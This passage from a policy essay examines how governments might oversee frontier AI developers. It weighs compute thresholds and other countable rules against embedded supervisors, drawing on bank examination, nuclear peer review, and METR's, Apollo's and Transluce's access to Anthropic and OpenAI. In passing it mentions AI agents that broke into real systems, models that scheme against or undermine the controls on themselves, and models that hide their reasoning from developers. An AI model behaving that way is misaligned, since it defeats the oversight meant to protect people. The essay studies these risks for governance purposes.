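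Dai responds by restricting the argument to "safety problems that are actually likely to gate deployment", meaning those that would delay a release. Dai's examples are a model that expresses a wish for human extinction, one that helps terrorists on demand, and, for xAI, "wokeness". The restricted argument still holds, but it applies to much less of safety research. For instance, a commenter doubted that Anthropic would delay a model because the document describing its intended character was mediocre. If the commenter is right, improving that document would make the model better without speeding up its release.

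Other replies accept that leaders wait but dispute the conclusion. One, which Dai restates from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is that solving a visible problem may be a prerequisite for solving a hidden one. Researchers might need to learn how to align today's models, for example by training them on people's ratings of their answers, before they can align much more capable ones. Another reply is that visible problems are usually easier to work on because researchers can run experiments on them, whereas Dai compared problems that are equally easy to make progress on. Trying to solve a half-understood problem may also make it clearer to everyone.

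One sceptic suspected that many obscure problems are obscure because they matter less, and asked for an example that had since become obviously important. Dai had left examples out of the essay, expecting readers to dismiss any problem they could not yet see, but later published a list. The case is weakest here, because rushing past the hidden problems does little harm if they are unimportant, and a general argument about hidden problems cannot show how important they are.

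### What leaders understand and what inspectors can count

Dai calls a problem "legible" if leaders understand it. That does not require Scott's standard form, let alone a number.

Company leaders understand why a model should not help build a biological weapon, although that danger has no agreed unit. They also understand the concentration of power, and some may welcome it. By contrast, the 36.4 per cent in Google's report is precise, but hardly any minister could interpret it without help.

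The difference matters for premise 4, which holds that the uncovered risks would get more attention if policy did not lean towards counts. If leaders neglect a risk because they do not understand it, a new measurement might help them understand it, but abolishing a compute threshold will not. Google's figures make a rather abstract worry, that models may stop disclosing their reasoning, concrete enough for a newspaper to report. Dai's argument is therefore at least as good a reason to measure more things as to measure fewer.

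Counts could still do harm by giving false reassurance, which Dai's argument helps to explain. A company that has crossed a threshold, published its framework and met every deadline can tell the public that it has done what the law requires. If legislators take this to mean that the model is safe, they may stop asking about the risks the law does not cover. Unlike crowding out, this does not require any money or staff to move. The remedy also differs, since a regulator can correct a false impression by saying plainly what a rule does not cover, without giving up the rule.

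### Whether weaker counts would help the neglected risks

Crowding out requires a roughly fixed supply of staff, money and legislative time, so that an office that uses more of it on chips has less for everything else. Weakening the countable levers should then free some of it for other risks.

The United States came close to trying this in 2025, when it dropped both the federal compute threshold and the worldwide chip quotas. Attention to hidden risks did not obviously increase, and the government took the word "safety" out of its AI institute's name. But an administration that disliked AI regulation made all three decisions, so this poor experiment shows only that removing counts is not enough to increase attention to hidden risks.

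In the autumn of 2026, attention to misaligned AI agents and attention to chips rose together, which is hard to square with a fixed supply of attention. The White House accord on internal controls, which has no numerical trigger, dates from September 29. The next day, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI", where METR's president discussed the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents with AI agents (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). In November the government also tightened its chip limits. Both kinds of attention probably rose because of that summer's incidents and a general alarm about AI. Within a single office, one kind of work may still have displaced another.

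Britain offers some support for premise 4. If counts crowd out other work, a country with fewer of them should do more of that work. Britain has no compute threshold in law, and AISI, one of the largest public bodies that test AI models, investigated its own incident as a failure of alignment and published the results. But Britain differs from the United States and the EU in many other ways, and we can't infer from AISI's work on misalignment whether the British government pays more attention to the concentration of power or the gradual loss of human influence.

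Private organisations are a useful comparison because their staff's careers do not depend on pleasing voters or auditors. Anthropic's document covers four kinds of threat: misalignment, automated research, known chemical or biological weapons, and novel ones. It has no separate category for harms from many companies' systems acting together or for the gradual loss of human influence. Commenters on Dai's essay disagree about the gradual loss of influence. One considers it a serious problem that most safety researchers ignore, and another notes that some people find the problem obvious while others think it disappears once AI systems do what their developers intend. If specialists outside government neglect the same risks, officials' preference for counts is unlikely to be the main reason. However, Anthropic may have its own preference for threats it can test.

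The rival explanations work better for some risks than for others.

Novelty is a good explanation for the political neglect of misaligned agents, which attracted little interest until they broke into real systems and a good deal within months of doing so. Legislators have worried about the concentration of power for centuries and already have remedies, such as competition law, so novelty does not explain its neglect. A likelier explanation is that the people who would lose from a remedy are rich and influential.

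Governments may neglect the misuse of small models because they lack a remedy. Experts broadly agree that criminals could misuse these models, but nobody can recall a file once people have copied it. Disagreement about the risk may explain why governments neglect the gradual loss of human influence, which also has no obvious remedy and is unlikely to cause a single dramatic event that forces them to act. Even if legislators abolished every compute threshold, they would still not know what to put in a bill about this risk.

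Crowding out could still add to the other causes, but the best evidence for it so far comes from outside AI, in NASA's mass of safety data and the Bucy task force's complaint about export licences.

### Whether limits buy time for everything else

Some defenders of countable levers use premise 4 to argue for them. They accept that a chip limit cannot detect misalignment or protect anyone's influence, but argue that it gives researchers more time to work out how to do both. METR's review gives this view some support. If Anthropic's models are safe mainly because they cannot yet do enough harm, then anything that slows their progress keeps them safe for longer, even if they have faults that nobody has found. A limit on compute would also work even if no leader understood the hidden problem, which avoids the difficulty at the centre of Dai's argument.

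Suppose hidden misalignment becomes catastrophic in models that take ten times as many operations to train as today's largest. If the largest training run grows fourfold each year, developers will reach that scale in about 20 months. If a limit holds growth to a doubling each year, they will need about 40 months. Better algorithms would shorten both periods, and the extra time helps only if people use it to work on hidden misalignment.

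The levers that governments use now do not slow the leading developers in this way. California's threshold requires a company to write documents but does not make it wait. American chip limits slow foreign companies, but the most capable models come from American companies. The growth limits in the draft SAFE AI Act might slow the leading developers, but the draft is not law.

Export limits might still help indirectly. An American company that is two years ahead of its Chinese rivals can accept a six-month delay more easily than one that is two months ahead. But it also competes with other American companies, and limits on exports to China don't slow those down.

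## Supervision by judgement instead of counts

A government can act on something it cannot count by having trained supervisors judge it. To find out whether an AI company listens to its own safety staff, for example, it can give supervisors the right to read internal documents, question employees and sit in on meetings. The supervisors write down what they found and why it matters, the company replies, and an official with legal powers decides what has to change.

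The supervisors also have to answer for their decisions. A court or a second team can review their reasons, since there is no target to check them against. The reviewer can check, for example, whether the evidence supports a finding and whether the supervisors treated a similar company more leniently, but needs to see the evidence to do so. In Kaplow's terms, such a system applies a standard rather than a rule, so it suits a handful of companies much better than thousands.

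### Evidence from foreign aid

Natsios relied mostly on anecdotes when he blamed counting for USAID's troubles. In *Navigation by Judgment*, Honig (2014) tested a similar idea on evaluations of more than 14,000 projects by nine aid agencies. Honig's 2018 book of the same name adds eight paired case studies, according to the University of Oxford's *Navigation by judgment*. Staff navigate by judgement when they can change a project in response to what they see on the ground, instead of working towards targets headquarters chose in advance.

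Honig scored whole agencies because nobody had recorded how much freedom each field office had. The score draws on surveys of how donors work, including how far they use the recipient government's own systems, and on the opinions of aid professionals. It therefore measures freedom from control in general, which includes more than freedom from numerical targets.

Honig then examines how much each agency's results suffer as conditions get less predictable. Suppose two agencies both average 5 out of 6 in stable countries, but in unstable ones the tightly controlled agency falls to 3 and the freer one to 4. The freer agency has lost less, and Honig found this kind of pattern in the real data. The Devpolicy Blog (2018) reports that judgement helped most where the environment was least predictable. Judgement was also strongly associated with success where outsiders found it difficult to verify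 a project's performance. For example, it is much harder to tell whether advice has made a ministry more competent than whether a contractor has built a road.

Honig does not recommend discretion everywhere, saying "It's horses for courses" in a lecture that Devex reported. Staff can use discretion to do very little, and tighter control brings more oversight.

The agencies graded their own projects, and an agency that escapes outside scrutiny may also grade generously. But equal generosity everywhere would raise marks in stable countries too, so generosity explains the pattern only if it increases where conditions are worse. That could happen, since an evaluator may well forgive a project that fails during a civil war.

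A more serious problem is that the 14,000 projects provide only nine scores for agencies' freedom. The freer agencies may also have had better staff or easier relations with governments. The people whose discretion Honig studied run projects and mostly want them to succeed. The study is decent evidence that judgement works better than targets when surprises arise, but it did not test whether an inspector can find something a company wants to hide.

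### Examiners who work at the bank

Bank supervision is closer to that problem. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, has for decades kept teams of examiners at the largest ones. Each year the examiners plan which parts of the bank to examine. They read the reports that managers receive, test samples of loans and question the people who made them. They then grade the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on six subjects, including its capital, the quality of its loans and its management. If they find a problem, the bank's board has to say how it will fix it and by when. If the agency isn't satisfied, it can fine the bank or restrict its business.

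The grades are numbers, but no formula produces the one for management.

The best evidence that supervision by judgement works comes from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, which divides supervision among twelve districts that each give most attention to their own largest banks. The largest bank in one district therefore gets more supervision than a bank of the same size that is only the tenth largest in another, for reasons that have little to do with either bank's conduct. In 2020 Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser compared such banks. Those with more supervision held less risky loans and had steadier earnings, and they grew just as fast. However, supervisors also check ratios and limits, so the study cannot show how much of the benefit came from their judgement.

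Examiners have also missed a great deal. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase traders in London lost about $6 billion on bets, although roughly a hundred federal examiners worked at the bank.

Silicon Valley Bank is a more instructive failure, because its supervisors did see problems. When depositors fled in March 2023, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank was and, when they did identify problems, had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. The supervisors had access and expertise, and they put their warnings in writing, but nobody was willing to force the bank to act on them while it was still profitable.

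### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

American nuclear operators set up a system of mutual inspection after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Roughly every two years, their Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends about 20 people, some from other companies' plants, to inspect a plant for around two weeks. They watch crews at work, interview staff and compare what they see with best practice elsewhere. INPO discusses the problems with the plant's managers and gives the plant a grade, which it does not publish. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

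INPO cannot close a plant itself and seems to need the threat that the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission will. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO's president then told the owner's board that the company's management was at fault, and its two top executives soon left.

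American reactors ran much more reliably after INPO began its work. They produced less than 60 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90 per cent in the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became rare. INPO probably contributed, but the commission also tightened its rules and stationed its own inspectors at every plant, and plants passed to more experienced owners. INPO's effect is hard to separate from these changes because no comparable group of American reactors went without it.

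The reviewers' worst miss came in 2002, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Neither INPO's teams nor the government's resident inspectors had noticed. Rust had been clogging the filters on radiation monitors, so workers had to change them far more often than usual. The number of filter changes was one of the clues, and good judgement would have given it more weight.

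Nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, after the Chernobyl disaster, and it began similar reviews in the early 1990s. Before the Fukushima accident of 2011, its reviewers concentrated on how crews ran a plant and paid little attention to whether its design could survive a large tsunami. WANO later made its reviews more frequent and extended them to emergency planning and aspects of design. Its experience is a worrying precedent for a small field like AI safety, because peer reviewers tend to share the blind spots of their profession.

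Nuclear operators had unusual reasons to be frank with each other. The political scientist Joseph Rees called them hostages of each other, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Most American utilities in the 1980s were also local monopolies, so they lost nothing by showing a visitor from another state how they worked. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers, so an inspector on loan from one would learn the other's trade secrets.

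### METR at Anthropic

AI companies have so far turned to non-profits and specialist firms instead. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun to give a six-person team from METR "employee-like access". The team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team's members as they would to colleagues.

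Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. These include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic's models are built (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

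These terms are narrower than those for METR's best-known work at Anthropic, an assessment of how much AI speeds up the company's research. For that assessment, METR gave Anthropic the right to remove any non-public information. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

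A British parliamentary committee has since tried and failed to review METR's reasons. Its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the full text in November. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, refused on December 4. White (2026) wrote that the missing material could help other developers, and that the company accepted "that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11.

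Byrne's request is reasonable by the standards of banking, where the government sees everything and keeps the grades it gives banks secret from the public. In Anthropic's case, the public gets METR's conclusions, but no government body is entitled to see the evidence behind them.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

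Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for models that try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions for a six-week review of how well OpenAI tests for deception and similar faults. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on any request for more access, and can ask Transluce to redact its report. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but is not allowed to publish any results about such models. This restriction matters because employees' worst fears concern the models that the companies have not released.

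The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes over access. Somebody outside the company's management will therefore see the evidence, but there is no requirement that anyone in government see it.

Transluce itself writes that its access is not "employee-like". Critics told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal chat, and that Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The restriction on conversations probably matters most. When the Columbia investigators examined NASA's safety culture for themselves, they found that it differed from the organisation's account.

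| Arrangement | Who can end the access | Who can hold back findings | Who can compel a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank examiners | Only the government | The government | The government |
| INPO | The operator, at a high price in insurance and reputation | INPO | Nobody directly, though the regulator can close the plant |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, in agreed categories | Only Anthropic |
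| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, by not renewing a six-week pilot | OpenAI, including everything about internal-only models | Only OpenAI |

### Supervising the company instead of the model

All of these supervisors examine an organisation, whereas a compute threshold applies to one model at a time. *Entity-based regulation* applies to companies, and once a company qualifies, the rules cover its models, its security and how it makes decisions. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this approach in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They suggested that companies should qualify by how much they spend on AI research and development, for example $1 billion a year.

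Distilling a large model into a small one does not reduce a company's spending, so the small model would stay covered. The supervisors could also follow a model through training and internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test just before release could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company monitors every place where staff use it.

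METR has already tried a voluntary version of this supervision. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information on how they used and monitored AI. Each company approved what METR could disclose about it. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not anyone is about to release a model.

The American state laws are partly entity-based, since they use revenue to identify large developers and require a framework for the whole company. Entity-based rules do little about a small company with a dangerous model, or about model weights that strangers have already copied. They also give a company a reason to move risky work to a partner, unless the law treats the two as one entity.

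### Capture

Supervisors who spend their days with a company may start to see things its way. In 2009 the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed the financial crisis. Beim described staff who deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up. In 2012 the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner working at Goldman Sachs. Segarra said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about conflicts of interest, and she released secret recordings of meetings. The New York Fed denied her claim, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without a trial.

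*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes the case against METR in particular. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. METR is also small, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time.

Anthropic does not pay METR, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), so METR does not depend on Anthropic for money. METR's harsh review of Anthropic's risk report also suggests that the company has not captured it. But a supervisor that the company can dismiss may hesitate when a finding would cost the company billions, and nobody has yet seen METR face that choice.

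Banking has partial remedies in the rotation of examiners and in an American law that bars senior examiners from working for a bank they supervised until a year after they leave their agency. OpenAI's rules for its assessors also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. A legal right of access, like the one in the draft SAFE AI Act, would address the threat of dismissal but would not make assessors less friendly with the staff they work alongside.

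### Inconsistent treatment

Two honest supervisors can also disagree. Federal and state examiners take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule, so researchers can compare how the two treat the same bank. Sumit Agarwal and three colleagues did this in 2014 and found that federal examiners lowered banks' grades about twice as often as state examiners did, which means a bank's grade depended partly on which of them examined it.

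This confirms that judgement is uneven, but it also suggests a way to detect the problem. If two teams examine the same AI company in alternate years, a regulator can see which team is more lenient and ask it why. With only a few companies, the regulator would need a long time to tell leniency from chance.

Written reasons and a right of appeal protect companies from the most blatant favouritism, but they help less when the experts have no agreed method. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of how people might lose control of AI is not ready for auditing. There are no settled ways to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. An examiner's verdict then rests on opaque judgement that other researchers cannot criticise or build on, so Cotra would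 rather the evidence were public.

Publishing the evidence would help, but some of what supervisors need to see could also help a competitor or a criminal. Where publication is too dangerous, a second team with the same access could at least repeat the analysis. The British committee's request is a weaker version of this, because its members are not specialists.

### Too few supervisors

The most practical objection is the shortage of people. Evidence from banking does little to answer it, because American bank regulators employ thousands of examiners and have trained them for generations. If a government wanted 20 supervisors at each of five AI companies, it would need 100 people. That is about as many as the entire technical staff of Britain's AI Security Institute in 2025, and a sixth of the technical AI safety researchers in McAleese's worldwide estimate. Many of the people hired would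 have to stop doing research that supervisors depend on.

Not everyone on a team needs to know how to train a model. An accountant can trace who pays the safety staff, and a former accident investigator can work out what happened to a warning. Governments could also pay specialists more than ordinary civil servants, as some American financial regulators do. Even so, the first few years would probably look like METR's work at Anthropic, with a handful of people examining a few questions closely and not looking into the rest.

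### Agreements between rivals

Counts still have a clear advantage over judgement between countries that distrust each other. An American inspector with employee-like access to a Chinese laboratory would learn how it trains its models, and neither government is likely to allow the other such access. Inspectors who count chips in a data centre learn much less. A government could also easily dismiss a finding such as "the safety staff lack authority" as politics.

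The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) offers a little hope, since Russian, Chinese and American operators all belong to it. But it reviews commercial power stations, keeps its reports confidential and cannot punish anyone. Governments could perhaps copy it to share lessons from AI incidents, but it would be a poor model for a treaty that one side expects the other to break.

### A count to select, judgement to decide

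At home, a government can combine counts with judgement. It can use a number that companies can calculate in advance, such as training compute or research spending, to select whom supervisors examine. The supervisors then decide what is wrong, and no single score determines their decision. They can still use figures as clues, as they should have at Davis-Besse. Illinois's audits are a step in this direction, though the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

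The mixed design avoids some weaknesses of each part. The number leaves officials less room for favouritism in choosing whom to examine, and a company cannot pass simply by improving a score. The shortage of supervisors is also easier to manage if they examine five companies instead of five hundred.

Banking has used such a design for years, but the supervision of Silicon Valley Bank exposed gaps in it. The Federal Reserve supervises banks more intensively once they have more than $100 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank had about $71 billion at the end of 2019 and $211 billion two years later. It moved to a new supervisory group in 2021, which was still getting to know the bank while the risks built up. AI companies can grow faster than that, so supervisors would need to start work before a company reaches the threshold. A law could arrange this by setting a lower threshold for an initial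 visit.

A regulator that uses a number to choose what to examine also misses whatever falls below it. In the earlier example, three dangerous models out of 182 were below the compute threshold. If the regulator examined 18 of those 182 at random each year, it would have a 27 per cent chance each year of picking at least one of the three. Over four years with similar numbers, the chance would be about 72 per cent. Random checks would be too slow to prevent harm reliably, but they would eventually show that the threshold had stopped working.

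Supervisors also need powers they are prepared to use. The 31 open findings at Silicon Valley Bank did not protect its depositors, and METR has no authority to order Anthropic to do anything. A law could require a company to halt a training run until it has dealt with a serious finding. The official who ordered the halt would face an angry company while a rival kept training, and would be acting on evidence that most of the public may not see.

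Even a brave and well-staffed supervisor would miss some dangers. If a model hides its reasoning from its own developers, an outside examiner with the same tools will probably miss the problem too. Examiners may also miss harm that comes from many companies' systems acting together, or from people gradually handing over decisions to AI, because each company may pass its own examination honestly.
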